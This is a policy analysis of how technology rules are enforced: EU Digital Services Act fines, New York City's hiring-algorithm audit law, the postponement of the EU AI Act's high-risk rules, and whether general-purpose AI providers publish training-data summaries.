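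It is harder to tell whether pressure reduced the fines. X's €120 million fine equals 6% of its revenue for that year, which an Irish Times article put at a forecast of about €2 billion, though the same article described the fine as lower than expected given the 6% ceiling. The fine looks small only if the ceiling is based on Musk's wider business interests, which the Commission had considered counting. The Commission reduced AliExpress's fine because DSA enforcement was still at an early stage. The digital rights group EDRi criticised the first DMA fines as too low in *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025).

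The companies' nationality doesn't settle the question either. Two Chinese marketplaces account for €750 million of the €870 million in DSA fines, while Meta, which the Commission began investigating six weeks after AliExpress, has paid nothing under that law. This could reflect caution towards Washington. But proving that toys are dangerous is easier than proving that a social network causes harm, and Jóźwiak described the marketplace cases as low-hanging fruit. American companies received all €1.59 billion in DMA fines, though most of the companies that law covers are American.

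Pressure may even have been counterproductive. According to CEPA's *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules*, officials in Brussels and national capitals said privately that open attacks made it harder to relax the rules, because European leaders did not want to be seen giving in.

In January 2026 the Commission opened a second X case, an investigation into Grok, which users had prompted to produce at least 23,000 sexual images of children, according to Vergnolle. The case had no outcome by early December. Preliminary findings took seven months in the first X case and 31 months for Meta's scam advertisements, so a wait of ten months does not yet suggest that the Commission is holding back.

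### What the courts have decided

The first rulings on the DSA concerned the Commission's supervision rather than its fines. In 2025 the General Court, which hears companies' challenges first, rejected Zalando's and Amazon's challenges to their designation. Meta and TikTok won a case about the annual fee that platforms pay for their own supervision, because the Commission had used the wrong legal instrument to set the method. The judges left the fee in force for up to a year so the Commission could correct the mistake.

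X has asked the same court to annul its fine, and AliExpress said it would appeal too. Such appeals can take years. In an older case, the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over restrictions on makers of Android phones. The General Court cut the fine slightly in 2022, and the Court of Justice rejected Google's last appeal in July 2026, eight years after the Commission's decision.

The X case could also limit which companies the Commission can reach. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in court. It argued that the Commission had tried to extend its authority to American companies that were not present or operating in its jurisdiction (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission replied that it had a solid case and would defend it. If the judges accepted the department's argument, developers that supply AI models to Europe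 from the United States would have reason to try it too.

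## New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has no list of the employers covered by Local Law 144, its law on software that screens job applicants. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and one that decides it isn't covered doesn't have to tell anyone. The European Commission, by contrast, names every platform that must follow the DSA's strictest rules, so it knows whom to watch. New York has enforced its law since July 2023, before any part of the EU's AI Act or the state laws on frontier developers applied. There seems to be no public record of a fine under Local Law 144, and nobody can say how many employers have broken it.

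### What employers must do

In late 2021 the City Council passed the law, the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. It left writing the detailed rules and enforcing them to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which licenses businesses and pursues those that cheat workers or customers. DCWP planned to start enforcement in January 2023, but it received so many comments on its draft rules that it delayed the date to April to hold a second public hearing, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Happy Early New Year*. It later delayed enforcement again, to 5 July.

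An employer or employment agency that uses a covered tool must:

- have an independent auditor test the tool for bias at least once a year;
- publish a summary of the results on its website;
- tell candidates that it uses the tool.

Candidates may ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, based on one violation at the top rate every day. It also notes that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so the real maximum is unclear. Candidates cannot sue under the law.

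Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a hiring tool's bias figures but does not forbid them to use a biased tool. The theory is that candidates will avoid unfair tools and employers will want to be seen using fair ones. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

### What a bias audit measures

For a tool that decides who goes through to the next round, the auditor works out the selection rate of each group, meaning the share of its applicants who advanced. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one to get the impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give this example:

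| | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50/50 = 1.0 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40/50 = 0.8 |

If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but it doesn't have to cover age or disability.

Under the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal agency in this field, calls this threshold only a rule of thumb. In the example, the women's ratio is just high enough, but it would have fallen below 0.8 if the tool had advanced 39 women.

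The audit also leaves out applicants who don't state their sex or race. Suppose another 50 people applied in the example, left the question blank and did not advance. The audit would still report 0.8. If all 50 were women, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and the true ratio would be 0.53. After accounting for such missing data, Gerchick and colleagues found that many audited tools could violate the four-fifths rule.

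### Who decides whether the law applies

DCWP's rules cover software that uses machine learning to "substantially assist or replace" a human decision. A tool meets this test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Coverage therefore depends on both what the software does and how the employer uses it. Suppose two companies rent the same program to score applicants. One gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview 35%, so it needs an audit. The other reverses the two percentages and needs none. Outsiders can't see the weights, and the law provides no way to challenge an employer's view of its own process. Lawyers could advise almost any employer on how to stay outside the definition, and the advice would often be legitimate.

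### What researchers could count

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The obvious reading is that 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the study rejects it. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why an investigator might find nothing. The employer may:

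1. not use such a tool;
2. use one but not know about the law;
3. have decided that its tool falls outside the definition;
4. still be looking for an auditor;
5. have an audit but keep it private to limit its legal risk;
6. send its notices by email or post;
7. have published the documents somewhere hard to find.

The first and sixth are lawful, the second, fourth and fifth are violations, and the third could be either. Whether the seventh is lawful depends on how hard the documents are to find, since the rules require them to be in a clear and conspicuous place. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because a researcher can count employers that comply but not those that don't.

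The share of covered employers that complied is unknown because there is no reliable figure for how many employers use covered tools. Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread. The 18 audits would mean a compliance rate of about 9% if half of the 391 employers used covered tools, and about 46% if only a tenth did.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer and found little more. After hundreds of hours over more than a year, they had found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, by early November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but the law may not cover much of that software. The city keeps no public collection of audits, so the team searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address,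 and one report disappeared before the team could check it.

The published results look good. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the audits Wright's team collected were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a poor result has good reason not to publish it, so the published audits probably show better results than the full set would.

### The Comptroller's audit

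The best evidence on the regulator is a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, which covered DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same 32 and found 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality and independence of the companies' audits, the data and methods, and whether the results were public. These violations are unproven, and one company may account for several. Even so, the gap suggests that DCWP's staff either didn't look closely or didn't know what to look for. The city's technology office had experts who could have helped, but DCWP hardly used them.

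Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from published Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of companies with bias audits. DCWP therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply. Its sample left out employers that had published nothing, where the more serious violations are likely to be.

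The auditors also tested whether a job applicant could complain. They called 311, the city's general help line, and most of their calls (75%, according to DLA Piper) never reached DCWP. Staff often sent callers to other agencies and told one to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP's website had no clear instructions for this kind of complaint, and the city didn't record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring software. The audit found two real complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post.

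DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, proper records, better reviews of bias audits with the technology office's help, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations, though it said it might look at some.

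### After the audit

Several advisers to employers forecast stricter enforcement. DLA Piper thought employers might face a more stringent approach, and Timko and Schmidt told them to prepare for one. All of them stood to profit from the forecast, since Timko and Schmidt's firm carries out bias audits and law firms advise on compliance. Still, it was reasonable, because within weeks of the audit the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, appointed a more aggressive regulator, Samuel Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden.

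DCWP has since become much more active, but not, as far as the public record shows, under Local Law 144. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, Levine (2026) gave the City Council a long list of cases in May, including $5 million from three delivery apps over minimum pay, a $1.5 million settlement with fast-food franchisees over work schedules, and action against three employment agencies for charging illegal fees. Local Law 144 also applies to employment agencies, but Levine didn't mention it then or in his March testimony.

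More staff may change this, though slowly. DCWP's authorized positions rose from 484 in March to 561 in May, the highest in its history, while its actual staff fell from 425 to 409. Levine said the first new positions would go to implementing major new laws.

Lawyers have had little new to report about the law. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation's review of the rules on AI in employment (2026) still cited the Comptroller's audit as the development under Local Law 144. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools, pricing models and customer-service chatbots in case DCWP asked about them.

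Lawmakers do not seem to have amended the law. The Council passed *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), but it only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. In May a council member, Julie Won, proposed an AI oversight office within DCWP. Supporters presented it as an answer to the gaps in enforcing the hiring law, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). DCWP's own new AI rule, which Sundaram (2026) describes as a proposal in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, would make companies disclose when customers are dealing with a chatbot and offer them a person instead. In August 2026 the agency's page on automated hiring tools still carried a note that enforcement would begin on July 5, 2023.

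Enforcement could still come. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The 17 potential violations would be an easy place to start. But a year after the audit, the stricter enforcement that the advisers forecast has not visibly begun.

### Why the law went quiet

The main reason is that DCWP waited for complaints about something applicants cannot see. A barista knows when a manager changes a shift without warning, and DCWP won $38.9 million from Starbucks in 2025 over violations of the city's scheduling law. A rejected applicant doesn't know whether software scored the application, how much the score counted, or whether anyone audited the tool. The notice is supposed to solve this, but an employer that illegally sends none gives applicants no reason to complain, so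 the worst violators are the least likely to attract complaints.

In June 2025, then-Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the Council that DCWP had not received many complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The agency took the low number of complaints as reassuring. The later claim that there was no evidence of widespread noncompliance was true, but the law makes such evidence almost impossible to collect without investigating.

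It is less clear whether DCWP was allowed to investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave it no such power, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it did and that DCWP rarely used it. The auditors are probably right, since DCWP told them it lacked resources, not authority.

Employers had little financial reason to come forward. Suppose 1,000 employers were in violation, DCWP received one valid complaint a year, and every complaint led to the theoretical maximum fine of $547,500. Each violator would then expect to lose about $550 a year, which is almost certainly less than an auditor charges. Following the law may well be riskier than breaking it, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case worth far more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered protection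 to employers that publish.

Mayuga acknowledged that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for this law. These limits explain the poor review of the 32 companies better than they explain the lack of cases, because DCWP carried out 1,230 investigations in 2025 and could have managed a few on hiring software. The capacity model assumes that a regulator knows who the violators are, but DCWP didn't. Adding staff who wait for complaints will not move employers out of the worse of the model's two stable outcomes, in which nearly everyone violates the law because nearly everyone else does.

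Asking employers directly would help more. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If that power extends to this law, DCWP could ask fifty large employers whether they use scoring software and how much weight the score carries, and announce that it will ask fifty more next year. The Council could also have made the law bind the companies that sell the software, which are far fewer than employers, although Wright and colleagues doubt that a city can regulate vendors based elsewhere. A simpler change would be to require every employer above a certain size to publish a statement of whether it uses such a tool. An employer that published nothing would then be visibly in breach, as a model provider already is under the AI Act if it publishes no training-data summary.

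## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules: missed preparations and a postponed deadline

The software covered by New York City's hiring law also falls under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act provides for much more institutional support than the city's law, through technical standards, official guidance and a supervisor in every country. Governments, standards bodies and the European Commission missed the deadlines for most of this work. In July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to apply, lawmakers postponed them by sixteen months.

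### The original timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. One group of high-risk systems covers uses listed in an annex, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. The other covers AI that serves as a safety component of products the EU already regulates, such as surgical robots. Companies that supply either kind must manage its risks, document how it works and assess whether it meets the rules.

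| Duty | Who had to meet it | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices; staff AI literacy | Companies and public bodies | February 2025 | Applied on time; literacy duty softened in July 2026 |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | European standards bodies | April 2025 | First one published in October 2026 |
| National authorities and penalties | Member states | August 2025 | Nine of 27 had both kinds of authority in June 2026 |
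| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | European Commission | February 2026 | Draft published in May 2026 |
| Rules for listed high-risk uses | Companies and public bodies | August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for AI in regulated products | Companies and public bodies | August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

### Governments without authorities

Each member state must appoint at least two authorities. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on sale and can fine companies. A notifying authority approves the independent assessors who test some systems before sale. States had until 2 August 2025 to appoint both and to set the penalties that the market surveillance authority could impose.

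Five days before that date, the Commission was still urging governments to hurry, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities to be ready*. The study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline, and that many had announced nothing or had not put their choices into law. In mid-September, Ireland, which had designated some 15 authorities, described itself as one of the few countries fully ready, according to Euronews (2025).

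Progress after that was slow. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, Marcelin's (2026) briefing for the European Parliament. The list, on the Commission's page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marked three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision.

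The latest full count, dated 17 June 2026, comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks and runs a website about the Act. Nine member states had designated both kinds of authority. Twelve had only a draft law, an announcement or one authority, and six had none of these. Germany was among the twelve because its parliament had not yet passed a bill that the cabinet adopted in February.

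Even the count of nine may be too high. The tracker counts Denmark as finished because a 2025 law named its authorities. But when the Act's transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes began to apply in August 2026, the Danish ministry said it was still working out who would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A bill on supervision had lapsed with the March election. The chair of Denmark's data ethics council pointed out that someone who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain.

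*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) gives a more favourable count, mapping 72 bodies across 30 countries and finding only two countries with no defined arrangement. However, it includes the expected supervisors in Austria and Belgium, though neither country had formally appointed one by June. The map is therefore more useful for identifying who will probably enforce the Act than who already can.

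The Commission says that it may bring infringement cases against states that appointed nobody. Its timing under other laws has varied, so governments have little idea when to expect them. It wrote to late states two months after the deadline for naming coordinators under the DSA, and it sent letters to 18 states over a similar duty in the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing, as Agence Europe reported. But EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) shows that the Commission opened cases against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over authorities for the EU's deforestation law almost three years after the December 2023 deadline.

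### Late standards and guidance

The Act requires companies to manage risk and keep their systems accurate and secure, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Harmonised standards are meant to provide that detail. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume it complies unless they can show otherwise. Standards are voluntary, so a company can instead choose its own way to comply and justify it if a regulator asks.

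The Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and the new one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. One standard, on quality management, came out that month. The rest were still in development, fourteen months before the postponed rules apply.

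The Commission was late too. The Act required it to explain by 2 February 2026 how to tell whether a system is high-risk, which matters to companies unsure whether the rules cover their systems. CADE Project's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* described the February slip as the second missed deadline. According to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the Commission published a draft for comment on 19 May. That was less than eleven weeks before the rules were originally due to apply.

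### What is known about companies

It is much less clear how many companies would have been ready in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules, attributes higher-than-expected compliance costs to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. It mentions consultations with stakeholders but does not give the number of companies that were prepared or had started preparing.

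The statements that filled the gap came from parties with something to sell or defend. Lewis Silkin, a law firm that advises companies on compliance, wrote in *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) that missing guidance and standards were making the August date unrealistic for many businesses. It also warned that the eighteen months to December 2027 would be less generous than they sounded, because a company would have to audit its systems, set up risk management, write the documentation and, where necessary, pass an assessment. If that is right, a company aiming for August 2026 should have begun about eighteen months earlier, in February 2025, before the standards bodies had missed any deadline. Late standards therefore can't explain why a company had not started by then, although they may well explain why it had not finished.

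Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that policymakers should give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves". Andrews quoted it in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The complaint about the Commission and the governments is fair, but it is not evidence of how ready companies were.

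### Duties that already applied

Companies had some duties before 2026. The Act has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's overview *AI Act*. They include social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. Fines for breaking a ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and the rules on penalties have applied since August 2025.

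Those fines depend on national authorities. In a country with no authority, or no national law on penalties, enforcement capacity in the earlier model is zero, and so is a violator's expected fine. Cullen International (2026), a regulatory research firm, surveyed 19 countries in April 2026 and found that only Denmark, Finland and Italy had national AI laws in place, while nine others had proposals.

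In a letter written after the August 2025 deadline and published by the digital rights group epicenter.works, 31 organisations said that the bans could not be enforced and that people had nowhere to complain. They also criticised the Commission for not responding to biometric surveillance in Hungary. Member states compared their experience with the bans, AI literacy and market surveillance at a November 2026 meeting of the AI Board. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no cases or fines in its account of the meeting.

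The literacy duty fared worse. It was the Act's broadest obligation, requiring every company that supplies or uses an AI system to ensure that its staff understood AI well enough. After almost eighteen months, lawmakers replaced it with a duty to take measures that support staff in learning about AI, with no need to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, a week before general enforcement of the Act began. A company that had ignored the original duty was then in much the same position as one that had trained all its staff, but had not paid for the training.

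### From refusal to postponement

In the summer of 2025, as calls for a delay grew, Commission representatives promised to keep to the Act's timetable. Andrews reports that both American and European businesses pushed for the delay, and that some EU lawmakers later asked how much Big Tech had influenced the outcome, given that the US government had lobbied for lighter rules for months.

The promise lasted until November, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that would delay the rules for the listed high-risk uses by up to sixteen months. The rules would apply once standards or other support were available, or on a final date if they were not. In January 2026 a senior Commission official, Renate Nikolay, told a committee of the European Parliament that the standards were not ready and that the extra time would let the Commission put the whole system in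 place.

The 31 organisations had objected before the proposal appeared, focusing more on governments than on companies. They said that talk of stopping the clock made governments hesitate to pass national laws, because the EU might change the Act and waste their work. The missing laws and authorities then became a reason to stop the clock. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example follows the same pattern, but here governments were among those acting on the expectation that policy would change. The letter offers no direct evidence of what ministers were thinking, and some states would have been late anyway, as several were with the DSA, which nobody was proposing to postpone. But the letter described the cycle months before the regulation listed late national authorities among its reasons for delay.

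The organisations also said that industry was largely responsible for the late standards. The claim is plausible, because companies' experts help to write standards. If it is true, it counts against the readiness-based start, which would have let an industry delay its own rules by working slowly on the standards that triggered them.

In Andrews' article, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, criticized the proposal for leaving companies unsure which date would apply while it was pending. She also thought it gave the impression that the Commission had put more effort into changing the law than into meeting its own duties under it.

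Lawmakers rejected the readiness-based start. The final text has fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication, because the original deadline was so close.

### What changed and what did not

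Besides changing the dates, the regulation narrows the high-risk rules. A component now counts as a safety component mainly if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, so a feature that only makes a machine more efficient usually doesn't count. AI in machinery moves from the Act's procedures to the EU's machinery law, which must contain equivalent requirements by August 2028. The Commission may also waive particular duties where product safety laws already give the same protection.

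From 2 December 2026, the regulation also bans AI systems that create realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company that did not design its system for this can still break the ban if such output is foreseeable and the company lacks adequate safeguards.

It also gives more work to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those built into the largest online platforms. It can inspect, accept binding commitments and impose fines. This partly makes up for the missing national authorities, because supervision of some of the most widely used systems no longer depends on them. It does not help a job applicant in a country without an authority who wants to complain about a smaller firm's CV software.

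The regulation left several dates unchanged. The transparency rules began on 2 August 2026, although generative systems already on the market had until December to start marking their output as artificial. The duties for general-purpose models, covered in the next section, kept their timetable. The August 2025 deadline for governments to appoint national authorities also stayed in place, so states that have appointed nobody are still in breach, while the companies they should supervise have more time.

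### Colorado and South Korea

In 2024, Colorado passed a law to protect people from discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, with a start date of February 2026. In August 2025, after failing to agree on a rewrite, its legislature moved the date to the end of June 2026. As in Brussels, lawmakers postponed the duty before it took effect, and they used the delay to reconsider what the law should require.

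South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, but the government had announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year. This forbearance, much like the EU's approach to card payments, lets officials find out what goes wrong before they penalise anyone. The government gave up little by waiting, since fines are at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The weakness is that the grace period has no fixed end, so companies cannot plan around it.

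### Did the delay reward waiting?

One strong argument for the delay is that in most of the EU nobody could have enforced the high-risk rules in August 2026. Keeping the date would have meant that some companies paid to comply while others ignored the rules with no authority to stop them, and a rule that starts that way can quickly lose credibility.

The claim that companies could not comply has weaker support. As the Future of Life Institute explains, only some biometric systems in the listed high-risk group need outside assessment, so a firm that sells CV-sorting software can assess its own product. Without standards, such a firm risked doing too much or too little, but it could have started preparing. Makers of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, more often need an outside assessor, and so depend more on the missing notifying authorities. Yet they received twelve extra months,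 against sixteen for the listed group, partly because their deadline was already a year later.

The EU could also have kept the August 2026 deadline and told authorities not to fine companies that had filed a plan and were following it, as the European Banking Authority did with card payments. But many states had no authority to receive the plans. Lawmakers could still have attached conditions to the extension, like those they set for medical devices in 2023. For example, a company might have had to register its system, or name the person responsible for compliance, by the end of 2026. The extension for high-risk AI requires nothing of companies before the new dates, so it will not show the EU which companies have started preparing.

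One clause gives companies a reason to launch high-risk systems early instead of preparing to comply. Systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company has sold one unit of a model by then, it can go on selling identical ones. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030, but a private employer could use an unchanged hiring tool indefinitely. The exemption was in the original Act, and the postponement extends it to every system launched in the additional sixteen months. A vendor with a nearly finished product is now better off launching it in November 2027 than in January 2028.

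The outcome can't show whether companies had counted on the delay, because unprepared companies look the same whether they were confused, short of money or expecting a delay. The delay was probably right, given how little the public side had finished. But its terms were too generous, and they make the next deadline harder to defend. Companies watched the Commission rule out a delay and then propose one within a few months, so they surely think a second extension is more likely than they once thought the first was.

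There are some signs of better preparation. In November 2026 the Commission asked for comments on a template for the rights impact assessment that some users of high-risk systems must carry out, according to Uuk's newsletter. That is more than a year before the duty applies. Lawmakers also told the Commission to have its supporting measures in place in good time, but set no penalty if it doesn't. If most standards are still missing in the summer of 2027, companies can make the same argument for a second extension, and it will be just as hard to refuse.

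## General-purpose AI models in the EU: a year of duties without penalties

The EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The companies that supply these models, such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral, have had legal duties since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine them only on 2 August 2026, so for a year providers could ignore their duties without risking a penalty.

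Lawmakers wrote this gap into the original Act, so it was neither an extension nor forbearance by the Commission, which could not yet impose fines. It created something close to a natural experiment, because one of the duties was to publish a document that anyone could look for before and after fines became possible.

### What providers must do

Every provider must document its models for regulators and for firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists further duties for providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks". These providers must address the risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over a model, and report serious incidents without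 undue delay.

The training-data summary is the easiest of these duties to check from outside. Providers must use a template that the European Commission published on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. They must describe the types and rough amounts of data, the large public datasets they used, the web crawlers they ran, and any use of their customers' data. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, or a shorter list if they are small companies. The Commission requires them to publish the summary on their own website no later than the model's release in the EU. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027.

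The other duties are less precise. The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can sign it or show compliance in another way. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed. By signing, they committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

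Parts of the code were still hard to interpret when enforcement began. Commitment 8 requires signatories to decide who in the company oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission study with a detailed checklist for this commitment, came out in late October, almost three months after fines became possible.

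Besides fining providers, the AI Office can demand documents, test a model, and order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Before issuing such an order, it will usually hold talks in which the company can offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can also be fined for giving a misleading answer to a request for information or, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, for refusing to answer.

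The AI Office had none of these powers in the first year. MLex reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientific experts to look into possible violations, but that panel first met only shortly before August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision in that period as very cooperative.

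### From five summaries to 80

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and at Mozilla searched for the required public summaries of training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that they had found five by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. In early March, their article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that they had still found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Some companies had put a paragraph or two about training data in other documents. The ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported that only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models.

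By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries from 28 companies and other organisations, including all the leading American developers. It also listed 46 models that, in the lab's preliminary judgement, needed a summary but had none that it could find. Those models came from 13 companies, nine of which had published a summary for another model. The other four, Almawave, IBM, ServiceNow and Writer, had published no summaries.

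The lab has graded 64 of the summaries from A+ to F, using 242 checks. Each summary gets two grades. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade covers whether people can find and understand the summary well enough to act on it, for example to enforce a copyright.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models without a summary |
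|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |

Only 11 of the 64 summaries received a B or better for usefulness, and 27 received a D+ or worse. The best grades went mainly to small developers, several of them open-source projects. Small teams can evidently do this work, so the largest companies cannot convincingly blame a lack of staff or money.

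A low grade doesn't prove a violation, though Blankvoort and colleagues think poor summaries may breach the Act. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so even a summary with a high grade may be inaccurate. Mozilla, which paid for the research and employs one of its authors, wants companies to disclose more. The count is uncertain because providers publish summaries in different places and formats. The lab may have missed some of the 46, and some of the growth since January may come from better searching. But the Commission requires companies to make summaries easy to find, so a summary that specialists cannot find may not comply.

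### Whether the power to fine made the difference

The lab doesn't give publication dates, so it is unclear exactly how many of the 80 summaries appeared before August 2026 and how many after. The leading American developers must have published theirs after the search in early March, unless the researchers overlooked them. Some did so before or just as fines became possible, since Euractiv had already reported by 7 August that AI labs and the EU were at odds over "half-hearted" disclosures. Nearly three weeks later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had still provided little or no information.

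The timing suggests that companies prepared for the date when they could be fined, much as card issuers did before the EBA's final deadline, though there are other possible explanations.

A provider owes a summary for each new model, so the number of published summaries would rise even if companies' behaviour stayed the same. But major providers published no summaries for models they released in the first months of the duty, and some added them only later. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. The researchers found no summaries from either company in March, but both models now have them. Anthropic seems to have changed its practice only for new models. Claude Opus 4.7 and every newer Claude model on the lab's lists have summaries, but six earlier ones do not, including Opus 4.1, which came out days after the duty began. Release dates therefore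 explain which Claude models have summaries, but not why Anthropic started publishing them.

The code of practice probably had little to do with this. The code doesn't cover the summary, and large developers had already signed it by March without publishing a summary.

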